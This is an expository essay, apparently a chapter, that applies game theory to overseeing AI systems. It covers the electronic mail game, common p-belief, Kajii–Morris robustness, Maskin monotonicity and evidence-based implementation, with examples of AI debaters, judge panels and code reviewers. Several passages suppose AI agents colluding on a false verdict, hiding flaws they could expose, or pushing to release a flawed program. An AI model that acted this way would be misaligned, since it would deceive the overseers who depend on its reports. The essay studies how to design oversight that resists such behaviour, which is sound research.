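A short message can help different models coordinate even when they don't share a way of thinking. In the stag hunts of *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), models from four different families never coordinated without messages. When each could send a single word, they quickly settled on "stag", which appeared in 73% of the messages in cooperative rounds. This resembles Rubinstein's game with a cap of one, except that these messages couldn't get lost.

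None of this shows what a language model would do if the number on its screen were 17. A player 1 who reasons ten levels deep, the most that Zhang and Sarkar tested, and who expects an opponent one level below, would choose B at any number from 6 up. But Rubinstein's proof is in textbooks, so a model that recognises the game could skip the level-by-level reasoning and conclude directly that both players always choose A. It could also expect a counterpart with similar training to do the same. An experimenter could easily test this by running the game twice, once in its textbook form and once reworded to make it hard to recognise.

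## What counts as a small departure from common knowledge

Agents can fall short of common knowledge because their chain of beliefs stops at some level, as in the electronic mail game, or because they hold every level with a little doubt. Liang calls the first condition "almost-common" knowledge and the second common "almost-knowledge". A scheme can fail under one and work under the other. Game theorists also measure closeness by how unlikely a departure was beforehand, which gives different answers from the other two. A designer has to choose among these measures before she can say that her scheme tolerates a small departure from common knowledge.

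### Common p-belief

Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, made common "almost-knowledge" exact. They took the definition of common knowledge and replaced "knows" with "gives a probability of at least $p$". Write $\Pi_i(\omega)$ for the states that agent $i$ thinks possible when the true state is $\omega$. Then

$$B_i^p(E)=\{\omega : P(E\mid \Pi_i(\omega))\ge p\}, \qquad B^p(E)=\bigcap_i B_i^p(E), \qquad C^p(E)=\bigcap_{m\ge 1}(B^p)^m(E).$$

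$B_i^p(E)$ is the set of states in which agent $i$ *p*-believes the event $E$, and $B^p(E)$ is the set of states in which everyone does. $(B^p)^m$ means applying $B^p$ $m$ times. $C^p(E)$ is the set of states in which $E$ is common *p*-belief, meaning that everyone *p*-believes it, everyone *p*-believes that everyone does, and so on. Here $p$ is a level of confidence, unrelated to the chance of state *b*.

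Common *p*-belief can be defined without checking endless levels of belief. An event is *p*-evident if, whenever it occurs, every agent gives it a probability of at least $p$. A fact is common *p*-belief when a *p*-evident event has occurred and, whenever that event occurs, every agent also gives the fact a probability of at least $p$.

Ruth and Sam pass this test before they exchange any notes. If both have found the flaw, each assigns probability 0.8 to the event that both have found it, so that event is 0.8-evident. The flaw is therefore common 0.8-belief, although neither knows that the other has found it.

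The players of the mail game do worse, despite all their emails. A player who sees 1 or more gives a probability of only $(1-\varepsilon)/(2-\varepsilon)$, or 0.4975 when $\varepsilon=0.01$, to the latest email having arrived. Take $p=0.6$ and work up through the levels:

1. Player 2 on seeing 0 gives state *b* a probability below 1%, so he doesn't 0.6-believe it. Anyone who sees 1 or more is certain of it.
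2. Player 1 on seeing 1 gives only 0.4975 to player 2 having seen 1. She doesn't 0.6-believe that both of them 0.6-believe the state is *b*.
3. Player 2 on seeing 1 gives only 0.4975 to player 1 having seen 2, so he drops out at the next level.
4. Each further level removes one more number from one player's list, and no number survives every level.

The same happens for any $p$ above 0.4975. At or below that value, the event that both see 1 or more is $p$-evident, and state *b* is common $p$-belief as soon as the first email arrives. A more reliable connection raises the limit toward one half but never above it, though with a perfect connection the state would be common knowledge. If player 1 sees 17, she is certain at the first 33 levels, and her confidence falls straight to 0.4975 at the 34th.

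Suppose instead that the exchange is limited to one email with no confirmations. If the email arrives, player 2 is certain that it did and player 1 gives this a probability of 0.99, so state *b* is common 0.99-belief. Removing the confirmations raises the figure from about one half to 0.99. Morris (1999), in *Approximate common knowledge revisited*, gives a starker example. Two people who observe nothing have common *p*-belief in any event that is at least $p$ likely. If they then receive private signals arranged like the numbers in the mail game, a very likely event can cease to be common *p*-belief for every $p$ of one half or more. An overseer who has her agents acknowledge one another's messages without limit may therefore make it harder for them to act together.

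Morris also shows that the exact definition matters. One could instead require separate chains, in which Ruth *p*-believes that Sam *p*-believes it, Ruth *p*-believes that Sam *p*-believes that she does, and so on. This is equivalent to common *p*-belief when *p* is 1 but weaker when *p* is below 1, because two statements can each be 90% likely without being 90% likely to be true together. For any *p* between one half and 1, Morris constructs an event that is never common *p*-belief even though the separate chains almost always hold. The separate chains matter when players keep adjusting their strategies to each other's, while common *p*-belief matters for equilibrium.

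### What it costs to act alone

How much confidence do the players need? Suppose a player knows that the state is *b* and thinks the other will choose B with probability $q$. B pays $qM-(1-q)L$ on average and A pays 0, so B is better when

$$q>\frac{L}{L+M}.$$

With $M=1$ and $L=2$, the threshold is two thirds. In the mail game, a player who sees the lowest number at which B is still possible is never that confident, so the player chooses A, and the same reasoning then applies at each higher number. If the loss is reduced to 0.5 and the emails are unchanged, the threshold falls to one third.

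| Loss from choosing B alone | Confidence that B requires | Player 1's confidence on seeing 1 | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | At most 0.4975 | Both always choose A |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.4975, if player 2 chooses B on seeing 1 | One in which both choose B on seeing 1 or more, and one in which both always choose A |

To check the equilibrium with B, suppose each player chooses B after seeing 1 or more and A after seeing 0. When player 1 sees 1, her expected payoff from B is $0.4975-0.5(0.5025)$, or about 0.25. At higher numbers, each player is certain the other will choose B. When player 2 sees 0, he is nearly certain that the state is *a*, so he chooses A. In state *b*, they coordinate on B whenever the first email arrives, which is 99% of the time.

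The size of the loss $L$ matters much more than the quality of the connection. With $L=0.5$, the equilibrium with B survives until half of all emails get lost. Rubinstein's assumption that $L$ is larger than $M$ puts the threshold above one half, which is slightly more confidence than the players can have. A designer who can't improve what her agents know about one another may still be able to reduce what a lone objector loses.

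Monderer and Samet proved a general result of this kind for strict equilibria, in which every player would do worse by changing strategy alone. A player who strictly prefers an action when the others are certain to play their parts still prefers it when they are very likely to. So every strict equilibrium has some $p$ below 1 such that each player's action is still best if the others play their parts with probability $p$. Both players choosing B in state *b* is a strict equilibrium, with $p$ equal to two thirds.

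*Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs* (Oyama, 2015) gives a short proof that the equilibrium survives if the payoffs are common *p*-belief for that $p$. In the proof, players choose their equilibrium actions wherever the payoffs are common *p*-belief, and best replies everywhere else. Any player in the common *p*-belief event believes with probability at least $p$ that the others are in it too and will play their equilibrium actions, so no player there wants to switch.

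So if the payoffs are nearly always common *p*-belief with $p$ close to 1, there is an equilibrium in which the players nearly always act as they would under common knowledge. Oyama notes that this holds even without a common prior, which is useful for AI systems from different developers. But the theorem doesn't rule out worse equilibria, and some staged mechanisms fail even when common *p*-belief holds.

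### Doubts that were unlikely beforehand

A designer can rarely measure common *p*-belief. She might know only that her agents match her assumptions 99% of the time. Kajii and Morris (1997) studied what follows from this knowledge alone in *The Robustness of Equilibria to Incomplete Information*.

They begin with a game whose payoffs are common knowledge. A nearby game has the same players and actions, and with probability $1-\eta$, where $\eta$ is small, every player has the original payoffs and knows it. Otherwise, the payoffs can be anything. In either case, the players can have any information about one another. An equilibrium of the original game is robust if every sufficiently near game has an equilibrium with nearly the same overall behaviour.

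Both players choosing B is not robust in this sense when $L=2$. Suppose state *b* has a probability of 99% and 1% of emails get lost. If player 2 sees 0, either the state is *a*, which has probability 0.01, or the first email was lost, which has probability $0.99\times 0.01=0.0099$. He therefore believes the state is *a* with probability 0.5025, which is enough for him to choose A if player 1 does so in that state. The rest of the proof is the same as before. Neither player ever chooses B, even though the chance beforehand that either would be in any doubt about the state was about 2%.

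Kajii and Morris prove that, apart from borderline cases, a game with two players and two actions each has exactly one robust equilibrium. If the game has two equilibria in which neither player randomises, the risk-dominant one is robust. In a symmetric game like this one, that is the equilibrium where both players take the action that does better on average against an opponent equally likely to take either. That action is A when $L=2$ and B when $L=0.5$.

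For larger games they connect the probability of an event with the probability that it is common *p*-belief. Let $p_i$ be the confidence that player $i$ needs, and let $E$ be an event such as "every player has the original payoffs and knows it". If the $p_i$ add up to less than 1, then

$$P(C^p(E))\ \ge\ 1-(1-P(E))\,\frac{1-\min_i p_i}{1-\sum_i p_i}.$$

If two players each need a confidence of one third, the fraction is $(2/3)/(1/3)=2$. The payoffs are then common one-third-belief at least 98% of the time when the departure has a probability of 1%, whatever the players know about each other. If the $p_i$ add up to 1 or more, no such bound exists, and an event can be arbitrarily close to certain without ever being common *p*-belief.

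This condition gets harder to meet as a panel grows. On a panel of three, each judge would have to be willing to act even when less than one-third confident that the other two will play their parts, and on a panel of nine that threshold drops to one ninth. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a panel that doesn't meet it may still be safe, but its designer needs another argument to show that.

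A game's only equilibrium can fail to survive a small departure from common knowledge, even if it is strict. Kajii and Morris give an example with three players arranged in a circle, each choosing Heads, Tails or Safe. Safe always gives a payoff of one quarter. A player who chooses Heads or Tails wins 1 if the neighbour on one side chooses the opposite face, loses 1 if that neighbour chooses the same face, and gets 0 if that neighbour chooses Safe. The only equilibrium is for everyone to choose Safe.

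Now suppose there is a tiny chance that one player has different payoffs and will certainly show Heads. With information arranged in overlapping cells, as in the mail game, the next player thinks there is at least a two-thirds chance that the neighbour is showing Heads. Tails then has an expected payoff of at least one third, which is better than Safe. The player after that responds with Heads, and so on round the circle without end, so nobody ever chooses Safe.

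The counterexample depends on long chains of correlated information. Kajii and Morris show that every strict equilibrium would be robust if the players' signals about payoffs were independent, or if the number of possible states were limited. Judges built on the same AI model probably don't have independent signals, since they may well have the same faults at the same time.

A similar contagion can ruin a scheme for getting honest reports. *Robust Implementation with Costly Information* (Pei and Strulovici, 2021) describes two investigators who can each pay to learn whether a defendant is guilty. Each receives a fixed reward if their reports match. The court convicts if both report guilt, acquits if both report innocence, and tosses a coin if they disagree. If the payoffs are common knowledge and the reward is large enough, there is an equilibrium in which both investigate and tell the truth.

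Suppose there is a tiny chance that investigator 1 is a friend of the defendant and will report innocence regardless. Under some information structures, investigator 2 can receive a signal that makes him think this is more likely than not, so he reports innocence too. The doubt spreads until both always report innocence, which is the only equilibrium.

Ignoring the cost of investigating, investigators who receive a fixed reward need a confidence of one half to report guilt. Pei and Strulovici propose paying more for agreeing on guilt than for agreeing on innocence, and acquitting unless both investigators report guilt. With twice the reward for guilt, for example, the required confidence falls to one third, and the contagion dies out. An investigator who wants a conviction can't get one alone, so he has no reason to report guilt falsely if he expects the other to be truthful. They also extend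 the scheme to unknown investigation costs. Their guarantee is the weaker kind, that some equilibrium gives the right verdicts.

### Beliefs that agree up to a finite level

Rubinstein considered a situation close to common knowledge if the players' knowledge matches the common-knowledge case up to some high level. Weinstein and Yildiz (2007) showed in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* that a designer can conclude little from this kind of closeness. An action is rationalizable if it is a best reply to some belief about what the others will do, where the others are also choosing best replies to such beliefs, and so on. Every action a player might take in an equilibrium is rationalizable. Both A and B are rationalizable in state *b* under common knowledge.

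Weinstein and Yildiz prove that for any rationalizable action of a player and any number of levels $n$, there is another type of that player whose first $n$ levels of belief are almost identical and for whom that action is the only rationalizable one. So if a player has several rationalizable actions, for each one there is an almost indistinguishable type who must take it.

They illustrate this with two versions of the mail game. In both, half of all emails get lost, and there is a state in which two players gain 0.4 each if they attack together, while a player who attacks alone loses 0.6. In the first version, there is a one-half probability of a different state, in which attacking never pays. Nobody attacks, whatever number of messages is on the screen. In the second version, attacking always pays in the alternative state, even alone, and everybody attacks at every number. A player who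 has counted 17 messages has the same 17 levels of knowledge in both versions, but should hold back in the first and attack in the second.

An overseer could therefore question an AI system about what it thinks another system thinks, through any number of levels, and still be unable to predict its choice. According to Weinstein and Yildiz, the only predictions that survive slight changes in belief are those that hold for every rationalizable strategy. Arguing that the agents will play a good equilibrium doesn't make a prediction robust to these changes. But if each agent has only one rationalizable action, slight changes in belief don't undermine the prediction.

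The result assumes richness, meaning that every action is dominant in some conceivable state. Penta (2013) points out that this amounts to relaxing all common knowledge about payoffs, and that the resulting test is often unnecessarily demanding. A designer who controls the rewards may be able to rule out some states, but not if the agents have aims of their own, since an AI system might then want to object, or to stay silent, whatever the rewards.

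The alternative states in the example also had a probability of one half, so Kajii and Morris would not count either version as close to common knowledge. Under their definition, a nearby game can make holding back the only outcome, since that is risk-dominant here, but no nearby game can do the same for attacking. The three measures give different verdicts on the equilibrium in which both players choose B in state *b*:

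| What makes the departure small | $L=2$ | $L=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| The payoffs are nearly always common *p*-belief, with $p$ near 1 (Monderer and Samet) | Survives | Survives |
| The departure was improbable beforehand (Kajii and Morris) | Fails | Survives |
| Beliefs agree up to level $n$ (Weinstein and Yildiz) | Fails | Fails |

The row that applies depends on what the designer can establish. If she announces the payoffs to all the agents together and they believe her, the top row is reasonable. If she has tested the agents and found that they matched her assumptions 99% of the time, only the middle row applies. If she doesn't know how the agents formed their beliefs about one another, only the bottom row applies.

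### Zero-sum games

All the failures so far involve players who want to match or avoid each other's actions and whose interests are not directly opposed. In a two-player zero-sum game, each player can secure the value of the game (the average payoff when both play as well as possible) without predicting the opponent. But the value depends on what both players know. Suppose Alice makes two claims, one true and one false, and Bob can challenge one of them. He wins if he challenges the false one, so he always wins if he knows which it is, and wins half the time if he has no idea.

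In *Value-Based Distance Between Information Structures*, Gensbittel, Pęski and Renault (2021) define the distance between two information structures as the largest change in a game's value that can result from switching the players from one structure to the other, across all zero-sum games with payoffs between −1 and 1.

Suppose that with probability at least $1-\eta$ each player gives some state a probability of at least $1-\eta$. This condition concerns only the players' beliefs about the state. The value of every such game is then provably within $20\eta$ of what it would be if the state were common knowledge. In the mail game with 1% of emails lost, $\eta$ is about 0.0066 and the bound is 0.13. With one email in 10,000 lost, the bound is about 0.0013. As fewer emails are lost, the value always approaches the common-knowledge value, so Rubinstein's discontinuity disappears.

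Players in the mail game learn mainly about each other's numbers from the confirmations. This information helps them coordinate, which gains them nothing in a zero-sum game. Gensbittel and colleagues show more generally that signals have no value in zero-sum games if they are informative only when combined.

Another of their theorems limits this positive result. They construct an infinite chain of signals in which only the first depends directly on the state, and each later signal depends on the one before it. Alice receives the odd-numbered signals and Bob receives the even-numbered ones. In the $n$th information structure, Alice and Bob each receive only their first $n$ signals, and every later structure has the same first $n$ levels of belief. Even so, the distance between any two of these structures is at least some fixed positive number.

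The proof uses games in which the players report their signals and the first to give an impossible report is penalized. A player who is one signal short has to guess and risks the penalty, so no finite number of levels is enough to play nearly optimally in every zero-sum game. The distance in the proof is about $2\times 10^{-17}$, though the researchers strongly suspect that the true figure is much larger.

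The theorem needs a different game for each number of levels. In any one zero-sum game, the value converges as the players' beliefs agree to higher and higher levels. So for fixed debate rules, some number of levels is high enough, but the theorem doesn't give that number. The structures in the chain also approach a limit with uncountably many possible signals. If the limit has only countably many, as common knowledge of a finite list of states does, agreement at higher and higher levels is enough for all zero-sum games at once.

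These results assume a common prior, and they concern average payoffs rather than behaviour. Kajii and Morris illustrate this with matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Under common knowledge, both players choose at random. If there is a small chance that one of them must show Heads, that doubt can determine what each player shows at every signal, so neither randomises. Across all signals, the four combinations of Heads and Tails still occur about equally often.

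A debate's value measures its accuracy only if the rules always give the true side to the same player, because that player's win rate is then the rate of true verdicts. If each debater is equally likely to get the true side, each may win half the time on average, whether the judge always picks the truth or never does.

The zero-sum condition is essential. When Gensbittel and colleagues define the same distance using the equilibrium payoffs of all games, not only zero-sum ones, it becomes almost useless. If common knowledge cannot divide either of two finite information structures into separate parts, and the two produce different hierarchies of belief, the distance between them is the largest possible, however small the difference in beliefs. The debates of Elasky and colleagues therefore lack the protection of a strictly zero-sum debate, because proposer and critic can both win or both lose.

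## Which decision rules survive slight uncertainty

The results about the electronic mail game and its relatives describe what happens to the equilibria of fixed games when players fall slightly short of common knowledge. An overseer is in a better position because she writes the rules. If one game proves fragile, she can try another, so she needs to know whether any game would give her the verdicts she wants. Implementation theory, a branch of economics, studies this problem. In his 2007 Nobel lecture, Eric Maskin described its task as finding out, for a given social goal, when someone can build a mechanism whose equilibrium outcomes are exactly the desirable ones.

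The overseer wants to accept an answer if it is correct and reject it if it is wrong. This is an example of a decision rule $f$, which assigns an outcome $f(\theta)$ to every state $\theta$. The agents know the state, but the overseer doesn't and can only choose a mechanism, which consists of the messages each agent can send and a fixed table that assigns an outcome to every combination of messages. The mechanism fully implements the rule if, in every state, it has an equilibrium and all its equilibria give $f(\theta)$.

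### Maskin monotonicity

A program is either sound or flawed, and it can be released or held. The overseer wants to release it only if it is sound. Sam earns a bonus for every release, so he always prefers release. Ruth earns no bonus and prefers to release a sound program and hold a flawed one, so the overseer can let her decide.

But suppose Ruth gets the bonus too. Both reviewers now prefer release whether the program is sound or flawed. If some pair of messages leads to release when the program is sound, and neither reviewer would gain by sending a different message, then the same is true when the program is flawed, because the reviewers' preferences are the same.

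Maskin turned this observation into a general condition in a paper that first circulated in 1977. A rule is monotonic if, for any two states $\theta$ and $\theta'$,

$$\big[\,f(\theta)\succeq_i^{\theta} a \ \Rightarrow\ f(\theta)\succeq_i^{\theta'} a\ \text{ for every agent } i \text{ and outcome } a\,\big]\ \Rightarrow\ f(\theta')=f(\theta),$$

where $x\succeq_i^{\theta} y$ means that agent $i$ likes $x$ at least as much as $y$ in state $\theta$. In words, if the chosen outcome does not fall in any agent's ranking when the state changes, the rule must still choose it. The release rule is monotonic when Ruth has no bonus, because release falls in her ranking if the program is flawed. When both reviewers have the bonus, it isn't.

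A mechanism can fully implement a rule only if the rule is monotonic. Suppose the messages $m$ form an equilibrium in state $\theta$ and lead to $f(\theta)$. Then no agent can get an outcome it prefers by changing only its own message. If $f(\theta)$ does not fall in any agent's ranking when the state changes to $\theta'$, this remains true. So $m$ is also an equilibrium in $\theta'$, and full implementation requires $f(\theta')=f(\theta)$.

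The survey *Implementation theory* gives a converse result that monotonicity is enough if the rule also has no veto power, meaning it chooses any outcome that all agents but one rank top. The usual proof needs at least three agents, each of whom names a state. If they all name the same state, the overseer applies the rule to it. A lone dissenter can get a different outcome, but only one that would leave the dissenter no better off if the others were telling the truth, so dissent helps the dissenter only when the others are lying. If the disagreement is wider, the agent who names the largest whole number picks the outcome. This game is strange because there is no largest number, and *Simple Mechanisms and Preferences for Honesty* (Kartik, Tercieux and Holden, 2013) calls such devices unappealing.

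### Debaters who only want to win

Alice defends an answer and Bob attacks it. Each cares only about winning, so Alice prefers acceptance and Bob prefers rejection whether the answer is correct or wrong. Acceptance therefore ranks no lower for either of them when the answer is wrong, so a monotonic rule that accepts correct answers must also accept wrong ones. The overseer wants to accept only correct answers, so her rule isn't monotonic and she cannot fully implement it through cheap talk, meaning messages that have no direct effect on payoffs and that an agent can send whatever the truth is.

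Partial implementation also fails with two debaters whose interests are directly opposed. The table that turns messages into verdicts is the same in both states, and so are the payoffs, so the debaters play the same zero-sum game in both. Every equilibrium of a zero-sum game gives Alice the same chance of winning. If that chance is 70%, the overseer accepts 70% of the correct answers and 70% of the wrong ones.

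A panel of three that decides by majority does slightly better. If all three report the truth, none of them can change the verdict alone, so truth-telling is an equilibrium even when they all want acceptance. But all three always reporting "correct" is also an equilibrium, which they prefer.

The argument holds even when the rules, the payoffs and the true answer are all common knowledge between the debaters, so knowing more about one another would not help them. Courts have the same problem. Kartik and colleagues mention a planner who wants a defendant's payment to match the damage done, although the size of the damage does not change how either party ranks the possible payments.

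Real debates can avoid this problem because the judge can check claims as well as read the debaters' messages. In the prime-counting debate, Alice and Bob narrow their disagreement to a single number, which the judge then tests. If Alice has said that 91 is prime, the judge will find that it is 7 times 13, whatever the debaters say. If the judge couldn't test the number, Alice and Bob would simply contradict each other, and twenty rounds of argument would give the judge no information. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, the AI judges that passed on a critic's objection as testimony, without checking it, were in nearly the same position.

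### Evidence and who holds it

The game needs some input that depends on the truth, and the debaters can supply it if some messages are available only in some states. Kartik and Tercieux's *Implementation with Evidence* (2008) extends Maskin's theory to this case and defines evidence broadly, as anything an agent can submit at a cost that depends on the state. If true answers are easier to argue for than false ones, a good argument counts as evidence. Hard evidence is the extreme case, free to submit in some states and prohibitively costly in all others.

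Suppose that the agents have the same rankings in $\theta$ and $\theta'$, but the rule chooses different outcomes. With hard evidence, Kartik and Tercieux show that at least one of two conditions must then hold:

- The evidence that the agents submit in $\theta$ is not all available in $\theta'$.
- Some agent has evidence in $\theta'$ that it lacks in $\theta$, and $f(\theta)$ is not that agent's favourite outcome in $\theta'$.

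The second condition means that whoever can expose an error must gain from exposing it. For the overseer's rule this gives four cases:

| Evidence | Only holder | Can the rule work? |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw, which exists only if the answer is wrong | Bob | Yes: reject if Bob shows a flaw, otherwise accept |
| The same flaw | Alice | No, because she gains by hiding it |
| A proof, which exists only if the answer is correct | Alice | Yes: accept if Alice shows a proof, otherwise reject |
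| The same proof | Bob | No, because he gains by hiding it |

Neither of the workable schemes relies on common knowledge between the debaters. Bob shows any flaw he finds, whatever he thinks of Alice, but he has to find it first. If he finds 80% of flaws, the overseer accepts 20% of wrong answers, however much the debaters know about each other.

Limits on length can also make a rule fail. Suppose the overseer wants to accept an answer only if two claims are both true, and Alice can prove either claim if it is true but has room for only one proof. If she proves the first claim when both are true, she can submit the same proof when only the first is true, and the overseer can't tell the difference. Kartik and Tercieux's condition implies that no fixed scheme works as long as Alice chooses the proof and the debaters care only about winning.

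The analysis leaves out mechanisms that choose at random which evidence to request, and these help. If Alice makes two claims, one of them false, and the judge picks at random which one she must prove, she gets caught half the time. If Bob knows which claim is false and picks instead, she gets caught every time. Bob does this in the prime-counting debate when he names the half with the false count.

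The assumption of hard evidence fits AI debaters best when the judge can check the evidence herself, for example by running a test that a program fails or by looking for a sentence in a document. It fits disputes over study design much less well, because an able debater may find a plausible objection to a good design. Even a technical-sounding objection is cheap talk if Bob can raise it just as easily against a correct answer.

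### A small preference for honesty

Kartik and Tercieux also found that the agents may not need any documents or proofs. Suppose an agent slightly dislikes reporting a false state and loses a tiny amount of utility $\varepsilon$ by doing so. Each report then lowers the agent's utility in every state except the one where it is true, so it counts as evidence. Every decision rule is fully implementable if there are at least three agents and, in each state, at least one has this preference and, whatever the outcome, at least two would prefer a different one. The last requirement is easy to meet if the overseer can pay small bonuses.

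But a tiny preference for honesty does almost nothing when two debaters compete for a single win. Let a win be worth 1 and honesty worth 0.01, and let $v$ be the chance of winning that Alice could secure if neither debater cared about honesty. She can still play the strategy that secures $v$, giving up at most 0.01 in honesty payoff, so in equilibrium she wins with probability at least $v-0.01$. By the same reasoning for Bob, she wins with probability at most $v+0.01$. Since these bounds hold in both states, the overseer is at most two percentage points more likely to accept a correct answer than a wrong one.

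Kartik and colleagues show how to make a weak preference count with only two agents, provided that the agent with the preference doesn't mind whether the other gets fined. Alice reports whether her answer is correct, and the overseer does as she says. Sam also reports, and if they disagree, Alice pays a fine of 2. Sam's report affects nothing else, so even if he cares about the verdict, he can't change it. When the answer is wrong, the payoffs are as follows, with Alice's first and any stake Sam has in the verdict left out:

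| | Sam says "wrong" | Sam says "correct" |
|---|---|---|
| Alice says "wrong" | $0,\ 0.01$ | $-2,\ 0$ |
| Alice says "correct" | $-1,\ 0.01$ | $1,\ 0$ |

Sam does better by telling the truth whatever Alice does. If Alice realises this, she tells the truth as well, since she would otherwise lose 1. No further reasoning is needed, so the scheme requires only mutual knowledge that nobody will play a strictly dominated strategy, meaning one that is always worse than some other. Alice also doesn't need to be certain about Sam. She prefers the truth as long as she thinks he is at least 75% likely to tell it, and a fine of 10 lowers this figure to 55%.

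If Bob wanted Alice to do badly, he couldn't take Sam's place, because he would contradict her just to get her fined. The scheme relies on what Kartik and colleagues call separable punishment, the ability to punish one agent without affecting another. This is impossible in a zero-sum debate, where punishing one debater rewards the other.

If developers train an AI system in Sam's position only on verdicts, nothing in that training makes it prefer honesty. The overseer can't reward honesty directly, because she would need to know the truth. The preference would have to come from other training and survive whatever training follows. A slight preference would also be hard to detect, because it affects behaviour only when little else is at stake. A slight preference of the wrong kind has just as much effect. If Sam slightly prefers to call every answer correct, the same fine pushes Alice to call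 her wrong answers correct.

*Epistemological Implementation of Social Choice Functions* (Matsushima, 2021) assumes even less honesty. All the agents may be selfish and know that the others are too, as long as their selfishness is not common knowledge. With three or more agents who know the true state, any decision rule is then fully implementable.

In a version with two agents, each reports a probability for the true state and loses the square of the difference between the two reports. A selfish agent does best by reporting what it expects the other to report. An honest agent also dislikes understating the truth, so it reports slightly more than it expects from the other. If a selfish agent thinks the other might be honest, it expects a slightly higher report and raises its own. A second selfish agent may be certain that its opponent is selfish but unsure whether that opponent has this suspicion,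 so it raises its report too. No report below 1 is stable for any of them, so in the only equilibrium everyone gives the truth a probability of 1.

Matsushima contrasts this mechanism, in which a gap far up the chain of beliefs eliminates all the bad equilibria, with the electronic mail game, in which the same kind of gap eliminates the good one.

However, the incentives can be extremely weak. If the honest agent's dislike of lying is worth 0.02 and everyone else gives the truth a probability of 0, the honest agent's best report is 0.01. Reporting 0.01 instead of 0 gains it only 0.0001, when the largest penalty is 1. A training process could easily miss a gain that small and leave the agents agreeing on a falsehood. Matsushima also assumes that no agent lies more than its material interest calls for. Agents that slightly enjoyed lying would pull the reports away from the truth.

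### What slight doubt does to the more permissive results

Economists have also tried to avoid the monotonicity requirement by restricting which equilibria count. One strategy weakly dominates another if it is never worse and sometimes better. An undominated Nash equilibrium is one in which no agent uses a weakly dominated strategy. Thomas Palfrey and Sanjay Srivastava showed in 1991 that if only these equilibria count, the overseer can implement almost any rule with three or more agents, monotonic or not. The agents' rankings still have to differ between states, so this doesn't help with debaters who only want to win.

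*Implementation with Near-Complete Information* (Chung and Ely, 2002) shows how fragile such results are. Its main example has two players and three outcomes, relabeled here to fit oversight. An AI system has written a program, and Ruth is reviewing it. The overseer can release the program, send it for a full audit or scrap it. The system always prefers release to an audit and an audit to scrapping. Ruth always likes an audit best, and her second choice is scrapping if the program is flawed and release if it is sound. To save money, the overseer wants to audit the program only if it is flawed and to release it if it is sound.

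This rule isn't monotonic. When the program is sound instead of flawed, the audit falls in nobody's ranking, yet the rule stops choosing it. The following mechanism still implements the rule in undominated Nash equilibrium. The system and Ruth choose at the same time:

| | Ruth chooses "scrap" | Ruth chooses "release" |
|---|---|---|
| The system asks for an audit | Audit | Audit |
| The system asks for release | Scrap | Release |

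If the program is flawed, Ruth would scrap it, so the system asks for an audit. If it is sound, there are two equilibria. In the good one, the system asks for release and Ruth agrees. In the bad one, the system asks for an audit because it expects Ruth to choose "scrap", and she has no reason not to because her choice makes no difference. But when she knows that the program is sound, "release" weakly dominates "scrap" for her, which rules out the bad equilibrium.

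Now suppose Ruth is only 99.9% sure that the program is sound, while the system knows whether it is. "Scrap" is no longer weakly dominated, because it is the better choice against a system that asks for release only when the program is flawed. Excluding weakly dominated choices therefore no longer rules out the bad equilibrium, even if Ruth is 99.9999% sure.

Ruth might think it absurd that a system would ask for release only when the program is flawed. If so, she would choose "release" and the mechanism would work. But the overseer would then have to assume something about Ruth's beliefs about the system, which the original result seemed to make unnecessary.

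Chung and Ely prove that for every mechanism that implements a non-monotonic rule in undominated Nash equilibrium, some arbitrarily small doubt introduces an undominated equilibrium with the wrong outcome. This holds if the players have strict preferences, or are indifferent only about matters that never concern them. A similar theorem covers mechanisms with several stages. Conversely, a slightly strengthened form of monotonicity, together with conditions close to Maskin's, is enough for a rule to survive slight doubt.

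The players in the proof are slightly unsure of their own preferences. If each player knows its own preferences and is unsure only about the others', a dominated strategy stays dominated and the problem largely disappears. Which case applies depends on why a player ranks the outcomes as it does. A system that wants release whether or not the program is sound knows its own preferences. Ruth may be unsure of hers, because her ranking depends on whether the program is sound, and the system that wrote it may know more about that than she does. Chung and Ely give a similar example from contract theory, in which an employer must judge future profits that depend on an employee's effort.

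*How robust is undominated Nash implementation?* (Kunimoto, 2010) locates the boundary more exactly. Almost any rule survives if the overseer is certain that the players have approximate common knowledge, but only monotonic rules survive if she is nearly certain. In the example, the damage comes from the rare case in which the program is flawed and Ruth is almost sure that it is sound, so the state isn't even approximately common knowledge. An overseer who finds no such case in a thousand trials of her agents is still only nearly certain, so Kunimoto's result gives her no more protection than Chung and Ely's.

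A monotonic rule can still fail if the mechanism is badly chosen. Kunimoto (2006), in *On The Non-Robustness Of Nash Implementation*, found that under some small departures from complete information, Maskin's own mechanism has equilibria with outcomes that no Nash equilibrium of the original game produces. Chung and Ely's positive result uses a modified version of the mechanism in which the agents can bring about only finitely many outcomes.

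### Getting the right outcome almost always

An overseer who can accept a small rate of error can also use a mechanism that virtually implements a rule, meaning it gives the right outcome with a probability as close to 1 as she likes.

The small remainder is useful because it gives the agents something to disagree about. Suppose that, for a flawed program, the overseer replaces the certain audit with a lottery that has a 98% chance of an audit and a 2% chance of scrapping. If the program is flawed, Ruth prefers this lottery to one with a 98% chance of an audit and a 2% chance of release. If the program is sound, she prefers the lottery with the chance of release. So the chosen lottery falls in her ranking when the program is sound rather than flawed, although the certain audit did not, and the altered rule is monotonic.

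According to *Robust Virtual Implementation with Almost Complete Information* (Kunimoto, 2013), any rule is virtually implementable with three or more agents, even if they slightly doubt that the state is common knowledge. For any error the overseer will tolerate, there is a mechanism that stays within it if the agents have at least a certain level of confidence that the state is common knowledge, at least that much confidence that the others are that confident, and so on for a finite number of steps.

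Weinstein and Yildiz showed that agreement up to a finite level predicts little when agents have several rationalizable actions. Kunimoto avoids this problem with a mechanism in which all rationalizable messages lead to almost the same outcome. The result therefore doesn't require agents to forecast one another correctly or share a common prior. It does assume that the uncertainty affects only the agents' beliefs, and it doesn't cover agents with entirely unexpected preferences.

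The theorem doesn't cover debaters who only want to win, because it requires at least one agent whose ranking of some lotteries depends on the state. Alice prefers the lottery with the higher chance of acceptance in every state. The overseer must also be able to reward each agent separately, at least to some extent. With only two agents, she needs an outcome to impose when they disagree. Whichever agent is telling the truth, that outcome must be no better for either of them than what the rule would have given. A debate with exactly one winner has no such outcome, because one debater would always gain from the disagreement.

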